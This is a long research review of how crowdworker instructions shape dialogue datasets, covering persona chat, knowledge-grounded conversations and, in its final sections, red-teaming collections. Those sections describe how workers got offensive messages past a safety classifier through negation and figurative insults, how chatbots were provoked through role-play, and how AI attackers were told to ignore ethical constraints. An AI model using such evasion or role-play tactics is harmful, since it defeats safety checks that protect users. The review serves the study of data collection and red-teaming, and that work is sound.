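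A worker and a model can treat the same persona very differently, as a conversation printed by Zhang and Traum shows. The persona was a reclusive streamer who was building a robot double. The worker ignored all of this and began as Billy, an electrician in Texas. When LAPDOG, a 2023 system, was made to continue the conversation in the same role, it abruptly generated a line about being a recluse who builds robots.

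Models could also overdo the instruction to ask questions. Dinan and colleagues examined why Hugging Face's entry in their competition had the best automatic scores but lost to another entry in the workers' ratings. In 100 conversations, it began a message with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. This count misses questions like "Do you have pets?", so people asked more than 12 questions, but the model was also an outlier in how often its messages contained a question mark. Dinan and colleagues tentatively conclude that too many questions lowered its ratings. Similarly, *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) notes that people can seem self-centred if they ask too little and nosy if they ask too much. The instruction to "both ask and answer" doesn't tell a worker where the right balance lies, though most people already have some sense of it.

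### Later collections changed who plays the character

In *When Crowd Meets Persona*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a Korean dataset in which only one speaker in each conversation had a persona. They chose 11 actors from 20 applicants, and each actor prepared a lasting profile with a name, a picture and a few facts. One was a "Hungry Sloth" who loved fantasy novels and hot coffee. Crowdworkers browsed the profiles, chose a partner and started the conversation. Each actor had a target of about 300 conversations over roughly six weeks, so they had far more practice in their roles than a Persona-Chat worker with a new character.

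The researchers told the actors to speak as the character and tell plenty of their own stories, which is close to what the Persona-Chat requesters had tried to reduce. But they warned actors with an unusual persona not to play it up too quickly, in case they ran out of things to say. Conversations had to last at least 15 exchanges, with made-up gaps of hours or days in between, which gave the actors more time to bring out the character.

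Two of the four actors interviewed said that some users kept asking them questions, and one of those two felt inspected. Two of the four found it hard to answer the same questions about their profile from one user after another. Repeated questions seem a natural result of giving one person a profile and inviting everyone else to talk to them.

The actor and the worker each filled in a survey after every conversation, and the 1,658 surveys show almost no correlation (0.044) between how much fun the two had. The Persona-Chat requesters relied on their own impression that the conversations had improved, and the Korean survey suggests that even the two people in a conversation may not agree on how it went. But Cho and colleagues did not try other instructions on a comparison group, so the survey cannot show whether theirs produced better conversations.

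*ComperDial* (2024) again had both people play characters and get to know each other, but used 40 screened workers from outside the crowdsourcing platforms. The requesters encouraged them to imagine the situation they were in. Anyone who found it hard to picture meeting a stranger could imagine talking to an avatar or a character in a game. Persona-Chat had given workers a character but no reason for the two characters to be talking.

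Some collections from 2025 no longer ask people to invent a self:

- In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), 146 participants filled in a profile of their real selves before receiving a random task. They could ask for another task if the first did not fit their experience.
- For the dataset in *MOOM* (2025), a model played the character. The five people who talked to it had few restrictions beyond protecting their privacy and avoiding inappropriate content.
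- For *REALTALK* (2025), young Americans messaged each other as themselves for 21 days. One pair wrote more than 17,000 words.

People who talk as themselves have no description to copy and don't have to fit five facts into seven messages. But these projects also changed who was talking, for how long and for what purpose, so comparing them with Persona-Chat would not isolate the effect of removing the persona.

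### Persona-Chat as a standard for human conversation

Researchers now also use Persona-Chat to judge whether language models talk like people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares simulated conversations with two human datasets, including Persona-Chat. The paper describes the workers as "subtly incorporating their character's traits". The original instructions, as reported, prohibited copying the character description but did not call for subtlety.

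*EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses Persona-Chat as the reference for scoring simulators, which are models that play people. One of its measures takes a persona and searches for the matching conversation among as many as 1,000 others. The easier the conversation is to find, the more clearly the speaker has revealed the persona. A simulator loses points if its conversations are harder to find than those of the Persona-Chat workers. It also loses points if they are easier to find, since people do not normally announce their traits at every opportunity.

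By this measure, some recent models come close to the workers. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, scored within 2% of a perfect match when prompted with the same personas. So the old complaint that models force their persona into every reply may not apply to it, at least compared with Persona-Chat.

But the workers were strangers with five facts each, a 15-word limit and software that rejected copying, and that design partly determined how much they revealed. Bao and colleagues' framework can use any dataset that records the speakers' personas as its reference. Readers found it much harder to match people to their personas in *RealPersonaChat*, so a simulator that now looks human could turn out to talk about itself too much when compared with that dataset.

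## What do workers do when told to hold a knowledgeable conversation?

In knowledge-grounded chat, the requester supplies reference text that at least one speaker can see and is supposed to use. The worker has to decide how much of the text to pass on and whether to add anything of their own. The requesters of three well-known datasets gave quite different instructions on this, but when researchers later compared samples of the workers' messages with the text, more than 60% of those sampled from each dataset contained something the text did not support.

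### The wizard and the apprentice

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) contains 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. In each pair, one worker played the "wizard", a knowledgeable expert who could see passages from Wikipedia, and the other played the "apprentice", a curious learner who could not. The researchers wanted to train a model to take the wizard's place.

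Smith and colleagues sum up the task as having "a knowledgeable conversation", but the instructions that Dinan's team quotes read more like a social introduction. The requesters told the wizard, "You have just met the other person, who seems quite curious", and said that the wizard was eager to discuss a topic with them and should aim to inform them. They also told wizards not to simply parrot the text and, if possible, to present relevant knowledge in a fun and engaging way. They told apprentices to talk freely, go into depth on the topic, and keep the conversation engaging and fun.

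The topics came from the characters in Persona-Chat. Another set of workers matched the characters' interests to Wikipedia pages, such as "Ariel is my favorite princess" to the page for *The Little Mermaid*. For each conversation, the wizard or the apprentice chose from two or three related topics and spoke first. Before each of the wizard's replies, the software searched Wikipedia for passages related to the latest messages and showed them with the start of the topic's article, about 61 sentences in all. The wizard clicked on the sentence most relevant to the planned reply, or on "no sentence used", and then wrote the reply.

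This set-up probably did more than the wording of the instructions to make the conversations knowledgeable. Only the wizard could look things up, so most facts from Wikipedia had to come from the wizard. Wizards also had to consider the text before every reply, and they chose "no sentence used" only 6.2% of the time. The wording dealt more with manner, asking for depth, fun and a reply in the wizard's own words. But the requesters did not vary the roles or the wording, so this is a judgement based on how the task worked.

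The role of curious learner seems to have had less effect than its name suggests. Apprentices asked a question in 13.9% of their messages and answered one from the wizard in 39.5%, so the wizard, who played the expert, asked questions nearly three times as often. Requesters also can't prevent the worker playing the learner from knowing more about the subject than the expert does. In one printed conversation, the apprentice says they are a lifeguard and the wizard replies, "Tell me more."

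### Two other ways to share the text

*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) describes CMU Document Grounded Conversations (CMU_DoG), a dataset in which workers discussed 30 popular films using text from Wikipedia. In one arrangement, only one worker saw the text and had to persuade a second worker to watch the film or to skip it. The second worker had to pretend to be interested and gather enough information to decide. In the other arrangement, both workers saw the text and discussed the film as if they had just watched it.

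*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019) gave both workers in each pair reading material and assigned no roles. The reading sets combined short Wikipedia introductions, fun facts from Reddit and, in most cases, a *Washington Post* article. The requesters asked each pair to have a naturally coherent and engaging conversation based on what they had read.

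| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU_DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the text | The wizard | One worker in 2,128 conversations, both in 1,984 | Both workers, with identical or partly different texts |
| What the speakers do | An expert informs a curious learner | One worker persuades the other, or both discuss the film and show whether they like it | Both chat about what they have read |
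| Information from outside the text | Possible, since the wizard can choose "no sentence used" | Forbidden for workers who have the text | Allowed, since workers can mark "Personal Knowledge" as a source |
| Minimum length | 4 or 5 messages each | 12 changes of speaker | 20 messages |
| Average length | 9 messages | 31 messages, with 21 changes of speaker | 22 messages |

The differences in length are weak evidence of the roles' effect, because each requester also set a different minimum. CMU_DoG has the most messages per conversation, partly because workers often sent several in a row, but its messages average only about 11 words, compared with about 20 in Topical-Chat.

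Topical-Chat includes a small experiment in which the software randomly assigned each pair of workers one of four arrangements of reading material. In two of them, both workers read the same material. In the other two, they had different fun facts or Wikipedia summaries of different lengths. Conversations in the training data averaged between 21.8 and 22.0 messages in all four arrangements, and messages averaged 19.6 or 19.7 words. Different material apparently didn't make people talk for longer, but the experiment could have missed a difference because every pair had to reach 20 messages before they could submit, and most probably stopped soon afterwards.

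Zhou and colleagues measured copying in CMU_DoG with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share. Workers who could see the text about the film averaged 0.22, and those who could not averaged 0.03. The 0.03 average doesn't show that workers made little use of outside knowledge about the film, though the researchers take it as a sign of this. A worker who talked at length about scenes missing from the text would also score close to zero.

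They also used the BLEU score to measure quality, reasoning that a good conversation should use more of the document. By this standard, 35% of the conversations were low quality. Those conversations were also the shortest on average, and shortness alone can lower a BLEU score, so it is hard to tell how many workers ignored the text and how many just wrote less.

One of the printed conversations suggests how workers treated the ban on outside information. A worker is describing *Inception* to a partner who can't see the text. Asked whether the film is long, the worker answers, "Doesn't say how long it is." But when the partner mentions *The Dark Knight*, the worker says they loved those films. The worker seems to have thought the rule covered facts about the film but not their own taste.

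### How much did the text support?

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, checked replies from all three datasets. Two students with a background in linguistics judged 200 replies from each, with high agreement, and sorted them into five categories. Most of these examples come from Wizard of Wikipedia:

- *Supported*: The text describes dragons as legendary creatures found in the myths of many cultures, and the wizard tells the apprentice so.
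- *Unsupported*: The text is about time-travel stories in general, and the wizard names a favourite Harry Potter film.
- *Partly supported*: The wizard agrees with the apprentice that romance is often portrayed as something unattainable, then adds a point about love from the text.
- *Generic*: The reply contains no real information, as in "Sounds good".
- *Uncooperative*: The apprentice can't find a job and asks what the wizard does for a living, and the wizard replies with a definition of marketing from the text.

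The researchers use "hallucination" for anything that cannot be verified from the text, including true facts, opinions, feelings and personal experiences. The term is more often used for false statements by language models.

| Share of replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU_DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partly supported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| *Total with unsupported content* | *62.0%* | *66.5%* | *63.9%* |
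| Supported | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Supported but uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

Most of the unsupported content consisted of the speakers' own opinions, experiences, thoughts and feelings, which made up 50.9% of it in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU_DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Workers also added facts that were not in the text, some true and some false.

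The percentages depend on who is judging and which text they check replies against. When crowdworkers judged 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, the share with unsupported content rose from 62.0% to 74.4%, more than sampling error alone would explain. The judges compared each reply with the sentence the wizard had selected, which averaged about 27 words. The wizard could select only one sentence but could see around 60 others. A wizard who combined facts from two Wikipedia sentences would therefore seem to have made one of them up, which may account for some of the partly supported replies. The researchers also left out replies for which the wizard had selected no sentence, which would lower the unsupported share.

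The hallucination label treats some workers as failing at a task that nobody had given them. CMU_DoG's instructions told workers with a shared text to show whether they liked the film. One wrote, "Del Toro is one of my favorite directors," which follows the instruction but counts as a hallucination. *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment* (2024) makes a similar point about Wizard of Wikipedia, where the requesters had asked for a fun and engaging reply. To address this, it had crowdworkers label which replies need a factual check.

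Evaluators can face the same conflict. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), raters had to mark down any reply that the document did not fully support, even if the reply was correct. They also judged whether the reply was likely to "catch someone's attention". A personal story about the subject could easily be rated as attention-catching but marked down because the document did not support it.

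Workers' opinions become a problem once a model learns from them. A model that learns to say it loves surfing is saying something false, even if it may have been true of the worker. When asked whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, one model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia replied that it was a nurse. Dziri and colleagues found that models could also produce unsupported content more often than the workers did. After training on Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produced it in 81.2% of replies, compared with 62.0% for the workers. Another model, designed to stay close to the text, cut this to 36.0%, but 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, often because it copied large parts of the text without responding to what the partner had said.

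### FaithDial's stricter instructions

Dziri also led a project to repair the data, *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), which hired workers to edit 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The wizard was now a bot that could use only the given text. Workers answered a series of questions about each reply, such as whether it contained unsupported facts, opinions or feelings. They had to replace any such content with information from the text, in their own words and in a way that fitted the conversation. If the text didn't answer the partner's question, the bot had to admit that it didn't know and offer something relevant from the text.

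In one conversation, the partner is afraid of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs. In the original, the wizard says, "I absolutely love to surf", and asks if there are many sharks nearby. In the edited version, the wizard explains that it is a virtual bot and can't surf, sympathises about the sharks, and describes how a surfer rides a wave towards the shore. The partner's next message, about sharks in the Gulf of Mexico, no longer fitted, so the worker rewrote it too.

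Workers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies and 28.1% of the partners' messages. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful to the text, compared with 20.9% of the wizards' original replies. The edited replies also copied fewer long passages, although they shared about as many individual words with the text. Both sets of instructions discouraged copying, but FaithDial enforced the rule with automatic checks.

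Faithful replies in FaithDial were also more varied than those in the original data. Of the original replies that stuck to the text, 98.9% mostly stated information. FaithDial's edited replies more often acknowledged the partner's message, asked a follow-up question or expressed an opinion that the text could support. So a reply can stick to the text and still sound conversational, at least when a trained worker has time to revise it.

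The researchers trained T5, a language model from Google, on each version and had people judge its replies. The share of replies with unsupported content fell from 55.8% with the original version to 23.2% with the changed one. Average engagingness rose from 1.72 to 2.33 on a scale from 1 to 4, which might suggest that being faithful did not conflict with being engaging.

But the raters scored engagingness only for replies they had already judged faithful. This left out more than half of the replies from the model trained on the original data, including any lively opinions and stories. The result shows that the edited data made faithful replies more engaging, but not that people would prefer them to the unfaithful ones.

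Tests on the other two datasets gave mixed results. On Topical-Chat, the model trained on FaithDial gave unsupported replies 41.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a model trained on Topical-Chat itself, but it scored lower on engagingness (2.20 against 2.56). On CMU_DoG, it did better on both measures, with 48.4% unsupported replies against 68.4% and an engagingness score of 2.14 against 1.57. These models are long out of date, and their scores are useful mainly as a sign of what each dataset trained them to do.

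### Do instructions cause unsupported statements?

Dziri and colleagues suggest that workers had little incentive to stick to the text, so they may have ignored it, relied on their own knowledge or even invented a persona. The success of FaithDial seems to support this, but its workers had a different task. They edited one message at a time, with no partner waiting for a reply. The final group had only ten workers, who had all passed a test, and a linguistics student checked their work every day. FaithDial therefore shows that workers can produce faithful replies under strict rules and supervision, but not how far the original instructions were to blame.

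The three original datasets provide a rough test of whether the wording of the instructions largely determined how much unsupported content people added. CMU_DoG was the only one whose instructions banned outside information, yet its share of unsupported content was slightly higher than the others'. With 200 replies from each dataset, the differences could easily be due to chance. CMU_DoG workers were also told to show whether they liked the film, which may have cancelled out some of the ban's effect. Still, the three requesters gave quite different instructions and ended up with about the same amount of unsupported content.

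The datasets differ more in how workers combined the text with their own material. In Wizard of Wikipedia, most replies with unsupported content also used the text, while in the other two most did not. This is probably because the wizard had to choose a sentence before writing. Someone who has just clicked on a fact about ice cream will probably mention it, even if they also want to say which flavour they like. The difference seems to come from the interface rather than the wording of the instructions, although the datasets differ in too many ways to be sure.

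People also add their own material when a requester asks them to use the information provided. Kodama, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2023), in *Is a Knowledge-based Response Engaging?*, studied 5,075 Japanese conversations in which one person recommended a film to another. The requesters had given the recommenders information about the film and asked them to use it. Annotators traced each meaningful word or phrase to its source. In "The action scenes are spectacular!", for example, "action scenes" came from the information provided and "spectacular" from the speaker. About 22% of these words and phrases came from the speaker's own knowledge, experience or opinions.

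Partners seem to have liked it when speakers contributed something of their own. In the conversations partners enjoyed most, 22% of the items came from the speaker, compared with 12% in those they enjoyed least. People who are enjoying a conversation may simply share more, so Kodama and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate 500 individual replies from other people's conversations. Replies that included something from the speaker averaged 3.31 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for those that did not. The difference is small, but it suggests that requesters who ban personal material may make conversations a little duller.

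The partner can also make it hard to stick to the text. Dziri and colleagues examined 45 of the FaithDial conversations and found that about half contained messages the bot could not answer from the text. When workers had to write a reply admitting this, they were responding to a personal question 30% of the time and a request for an opinion 20% of the time. A human wizard would sound odd answering "Do you surf?" with a definition of surfing, whatever the instructions said about using Wikipedia.

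So the habit of adding opinions and experiences probably came from ordinary conversation rather than from the instructions. The requesters either encouraged it or did little to prevent it. None of these projects tested how much the wording matters, which would require randomly assigning pairs to instructions that asked for either a fun conversation or one that stuck strictly to the text, with the same interface and reading.

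### Letting a model write the first draft

Several collections from 2025 and 2026 avoid the problem by having a model write some or all of the first draft. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a test for systems that look up passages before answering. Trained annotators wrote the questions, a model drafted the answers, and the annotators corrected them, changing 92% of the drafts. Each answer had to be relevant, natural, complete and faithful to the passages or the earlier conversation, but it did not have to be fun. Conversational remarks such as "Thank you" had their own label, so nobody had to find support for them in a document.

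*TalkFa* (2026) asked for conversations that were casual as well as faithful to their source paragraphs. GPT-4o turned the paragraphs into 4,184 short chats in everyday Farsi, and two native speakers revised them and checked that no message contained unsupported information. The chats share very little wording with their sources, so they are not just the source text split into messages. But neither participant in a chat is a real person with experiences to bring up, which makes faithfulness much easier to achieve.

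Crowdworkers had more freedom in the *Outside Knowledge Conversational Video (OKCV) Dataset* (2025). GPT-4 drafted parts of conversations about videos. Workers watched the videos, changed the drafts where they saw fit and completed the conversations. The requesters expected them to use outside knowledge and asked them to list their sources. These sources make the facts easier to check, although workers can't cite a source for their own opinions of a video.

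People still write the replies in some projects. For *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), experts wrote fictional exchanges between someone spreading hate and misinformation and an operator who responds using supplied documents. Experts given two documents had to refer to each at least once. Such a rule makes writers use the documents, but it does not limit what else they add.

Drafts also influence the data. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), the follow-up to *MTRAG*, lists among its limitations a likely bias towards its small group of annotators and towards Mixtral, the model that wrote the initial answers. An annotator who corrects a draft for accuracy may leave its tone, length and choice of what to mention largely unchanged.

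## How does telling workers to attack a system change the tone of their conversations?

Requesters who ask workers to get acquainted or share knowledge generally want them to be polite. Others ask workers to write offensive messages, or to provoke a chatbot into writing them. Asking for attacks very likely changes the tone, but it is hard to say how much of the change comes from the instruction itself, because a worker told to attack usually also gets a target that responds, a score to beat and a rule about which messages count.

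### Civility in ordinary collections

Some requesters ask workers to be civil. According to *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, the workers who wrote the conversations in ConvAI2, the competition version of Persona-Chat, were told not to use toxic language. A safety classifier, a program that labels messages as safe or offensive, flagged 3.9% of their messages, compared with 16.5% of messages from Reddit. The paper attributes the low figure to the instructions.

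The instructions may well have helped, but the workers also had more reason to be civil than Reddit users did. A worker who insulted a partner risked losing the payment, and the task was to swap facts about jobs and pets with a stranger for a few minutes. Reddit users write under pseudonyms, for no pay, on subjects that include politics and sex. Their posts can also be much longer than ConvAI2's 15-word limit, which leaves more room for something offensive.

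The classifier also favoured ConvAI2, because its developers had used ConvAI2 messages to teach it what safe conversation looks like. This can't explain the whole gap, because a simple list of unsafe words, which involves no training, matched 8.8% of the Reddit messages and only 0.3% of the ConvAI2 messages, so the workers did swear less. But a fair test of the instruction would need a second group of ConvAI2 workers who never received it.

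Requesters also remove rude workers' data after collecting it. Smith and colleagues, for example, discarded every rating from any worker who had used offensive language even once.

The conversation partner also affects tone. *Recipes for Safety* cites a 2015 study that found almost 30 times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. ConvAI2's workers talked to each other, so replacing one worker in each conversation with a chatbot might make the conversations ruder even if the instructions stayed the same.

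In EmpatheticDialogues, a 2019 dataset, one worker is asked to describe a situation in which they felt a particular emotion, and another listens and responds. The conversations therefore contain plenty of anger and grief, but they are weak evidence of how emotional people are when they chat freely. The task also doesn't make the workers hostile, since someone can describe being furious with a landlord and still be kind to the listener.

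Models trained on such collections pick up their civil tone. *Recipes for Safety* describes a chatbot trained first on Reddit and then on ConvAI2, EmpatheticDialogues and two similar datasets. The second round of training cut the share of its replies flagged by the classifier from 8.1% to 1.8% when it continued ConvAI2 conversations, and from 19.3% to 10.0% when it continued Reddit threads.

### Two ways to ask for an offensive message

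Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They asked two groups of workers to write offensive messages, meaning messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat between people who had just met online. The standard group only had to write such messages, while the adversarial group had to write ones that a classifier would wrongly mark as safe. The instructions were otherwise the same.

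The researchers wanted a classifier that people could not easily fool, and the title describes how they went about it:

1. *Build it*: They trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled as toxic or not.
2. *Break it*: Workers tried to get offensive messages past the classifier. They could earn up to five points per round, with two tries for each point, and saw the classifier's verdict after every try.
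3. *Fix it*: The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that had got through, then sent workers back to break the new version. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

The researchers collected 1,000 adversarial messages in each of three rounds, and 3,000 standard messages for comparison. They then had people label 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round, without telling them which were which.

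| Share of messages | Standard | Adversarial, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Offensive only to a reader with some knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |
| Bullying | 60% | 28% |
| Aimed at a protected group | 16% | 25% |
| Aimed at another group | 18% | 16% |
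| Sexual | 8% | 14% |
| Violent | 10% | 15% |

With only 100 messages from each group, many of these differences could be due to chance, but the drops in profanity and bullying are too large for that. Automatic counts over all the messages confirm that adversarial workers swore less and used more negation. Words from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of standard messages, 2.6% of adversarial messages in the first round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of standard messages, 5.8% of adversarial messages in the first round and 9.8% in the third.

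Workers who had to get past a classifier wrote less crude messages than those who didn't, but Dinan and colleagues found that both groups' messages were clearly offensive. The first group more often hid the insult in the meaning of the whole sentence, for example by comparing people to snakes in the grass.

### Did workers write differently, or did the software keep different messages?

The adversarial data includes only messages that fooled the classifier. Classifiers catch swearing easily, so this data would have contained less profanity even if both groups had written the same messages. In the first round, this requirement excluded the 25.7% of workers' messages that the classifier caught.

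The paper's test scores suggest, however, that the workers did write differently. On a sample of the standard messages mixed with safe ones, the original classifier had an F1 score of 68.1%. F1 combines recall (*R*), the share of offensive messages that the classifier catches, with precision (*P*), the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect. Setting *P* to 1 and F1 to 0.681 gives a recall of about 0.52, so the classifier caught at least about 52% of the standard messages in the test. That minimum is twice the share it caught when workers were trying to fool it.

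The share of messages caught probably fell because workers changed how they wrote. Workers could also have lowered it by cheating, sending harmless messages and calling them offensive, but this probably didn't happen often, since the messages that got through were clearly offensive.

This still doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. The adversarial group also earned points and saw a verdict after each try, which showed them what the classifier missed. Half the time, the software suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, and the paper mentions this only for the adversarial task. Dinan and colleagues also don't describe assigning workers to the two groups at random. The experiment therefore shows what happens when workers play a game against a classifier, with the instruction to beat it as only one part of the game.

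The game became harder as the classifier improved, and workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of five in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers then gave workers an excerpt from a ConvAI2 conversation and asked them to write an offensive next message. The average rose to 2.89, even though workers faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds.

The conversation helped workers because they could imply an insult without stating it. In one excerpt, a speaker says they love to read, and the worker replies that reading the menu doesn't count. These messages averaged 36.6 characters, compared with 45.7 in the third round, and only 1.6% contained profanity. The researchers did not collect a standard version of this task, so they compared the two instructions only on isolated messages, not on replies in a conversation.

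The difference in style mattered for training. A classifier trained on three rounds of adversarial messages had an F1 score of 67.6% on adversarial tests, against 41.8% for one trained on standard messages. On standard tests, the classifier trained on standard messages did slightly better, scoring 88.0% against 83.7%. A requester who asks only for offensive messages will get many crude ones, and a classifier trained on them will be poorly prepared for people trying to avoid detection.

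### Parallel ordinary and adversarial conversations

Some requesters have collected whole conversations with a chatbot under both ordinary and adversarial instructions. For Google's *LaMDA* (2022), workers had three types of conversation with the model:

- In *natural* conversations, they could start with any topic they wanted to talk about.
- In *sensitive-topic* conversations, they had to start with a topic that they themselves considered sensitive.
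- In *adversarial-intent* conversations, they had to try to provoke the model into making unsafe statements.

The second type, which resembles the controversy-guided conversations in PRISM, helps separate the effect of the subject on tone from the effect of the speaker's aim. Someone who raises religion because it troubles them will probably sound different from someone who raises it to provoke a bad answer. Comparing only natural and adversarial conversations would mix these two effects.

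Besides setting an aim, the adversarial instruction suggested that workers might have conversations "they would not feel comfortable having in real life". This gave them permission to be unpleasant, which could change their tone even if they had no particular strategy for provoking the model.

Anthropic collected two datasets for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In one, workers asked a model for help or advice, or gave it a task. In the other, they tried to get harmful replies from it, a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. In both tasks, the model offered two replies, and workers chose the more helpful one when seeking help and the more harmful one when red-teaming.

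As in Smith and colleagues' reply-by-reply method, the conversation continued from the chosen reply, so the rule influenced everything that followed. Suppose two workers send the same angry message about a neighbour, and the model offers one reply suggesting a talk with the neighbour and another suggesting revenge. The worker looking for help picks the first and may go on to ask how to start that talk. The red-teamer has to pick the second and is now discussing revenge, so the two transcripts would differ in tone.

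Anthropic's researchers observed that the helpfulness conversations tended to move in a more beneficial direction and the red-team conversations in a more harmful one. They had chosen the rule for choosing replies so that workers could fully exploit the model, but came to believe that it made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They recommended that others mostly have workers choose the more beneficial reply, even when the aim is to train a harmless model. A requester who followed this advice could still tell workers to attack and get less harmful conversations.

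Adversarial instructions also differ in the behavior workers are meant to provoke. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reprints several. Anthropic told its red-teamers to make the AI "behave badly" and gave examples that included asking for help with something illegal. Meta told its workers to get a bot to use offensive language and defined three kinds: hate speech, personal attacks and profanity.

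These aims call for different tones. A worker can ask politely for help with something illegal, and might get better results that way. Trying to get a bot to insult someone invites a more hostile conversation, and in Meta's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection the workers wrote about two-thirds of the offensive messages. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which released 38,961 attacks, found harmful output ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical replies that were not violent. "Adversarial" therefore describes the worker's goal and is a poor guide to how rude the conversation will be.

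### Chatting and probing

Smith and colleagues write that the style of a conversation has large effects even if the topic stays the same. Their example is whether workers are told to be adversarial, which they relate to the Turing test. In this test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The connection is presumably that the questioner, unlike someone having an ordinary chat, has a reason to probe, though Smith and colleagues do not spell this out.

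If the partner mentions a weekend at the coast, someone making small talk might say it sounds lovely and ask about the weather. A questioner might ask which beach it was, then return to the subject several messages later to see whether the answer has changed. The questioner would be more likely to discover that a chatbot contradicts itself, but the conversation would feel more like an interview, even if nothing in it was offensive.

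Leaving out an adversarial instruction doesn't guarantee an ordinary chat, because some people probe the system without being told to. Two of the workers who talked to Meena seem to have done this.

Smith and colleagues cite *Build it Break it Fix it* for their example. Both groups in that study were trying to be offensive, and neither was talking to a chatbot, so it did not compare chatting with probing. It is good evidence that people phrase an insult differently when they are trying to fool a classifier. Smith and colleagues' broader claim is plausible, but testing it would take an experiment in which some workers simply chat with a bot and others try to make it fail.

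### Comparing one attack instruction with another

Feffer and colleagues varied red-teaming instructions systematically, but their attackers were AI models. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. Instructions for people usually stated a goal and often limited what they could do, while instructions for AI attackers commonly told the model to ignore ethical constraints.

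The researchers took five sets of instructions written for people and had a model rewrite them into 45 versions, which targeted different harms and described them with varying specificity. The same model then used each version to write attacks on five target models, and another model judged whether the targets had complied. After removing failed responses, the researchers had 20,812 results.

The wording of the instructions modestly affected how often attacks succeeded. The success rate was 18.3% when the instructions named a broad category of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one and 17.3% when they added a specific example of the harm to elicit. Instructions based on original instructions that gave workers examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for the others. The rate was 15.1% for those that defined the harm and 18.7% for those that did not.

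The results for examples and definitions are less certain than they look, because only two of the five original instructions contained examples and only two contained definitions. The originals also differed in many other ways, such as whether they were for crowdworkers or security professionals. The results for the harm and how specifically to describe it are more certain, because the researchers assigned both.

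An AI attacker may respond to wording quite differently from a person. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm might make a model more likely to refuse. A crowdworker might find the same definition useful. All 45 versions also asked for an attack, and the researchers measured whether it worked, not its tone. The experiment gives requesters a reason to test their wording, but it can't be used to predict the tone of a human red-teamer's messages. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with people, and they hope theirs will encourage such research.

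### What attacking a system does to workers

People who try to provoke harmful replies also have to read them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affected 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans stereotype as less able. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to express this prejudice. Their instructions, which Feffer and colleagues reprint in English, were cheerful and ended with "Let's attack the AI!"

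Participants filled in psychological surveys just before and after the task. Their distress and negative emotions rose sharply, on average by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought slightly less well of their group. Their personal self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants. One reported a pounding heart and passively accepted the chatbot's prejudiced replies, and two others felt hurt and tense. But 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Participants also felt a sense of agency from helping protect others from harmful AI.

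The workers' most common approach was to have the chatbot play a prejudiced character, such as a job interviewer, and several based these scenes on discrimination they had experienced or feared. Telling workers to attack a system can therefore lead them to share personal material that they would be unlikely to mention in small talk with a stranger.

Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of attacking the chatbot from that of reading prejudice about oneself or doing 45 minutes of demanding work. A useful control group would read the same replies without having to provoke them. The surveys also don't show how long the distress lasted. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and had people trained in counselling psychology watch for distress, but a crowdworker who accepts a similar task at home may have neither protection.

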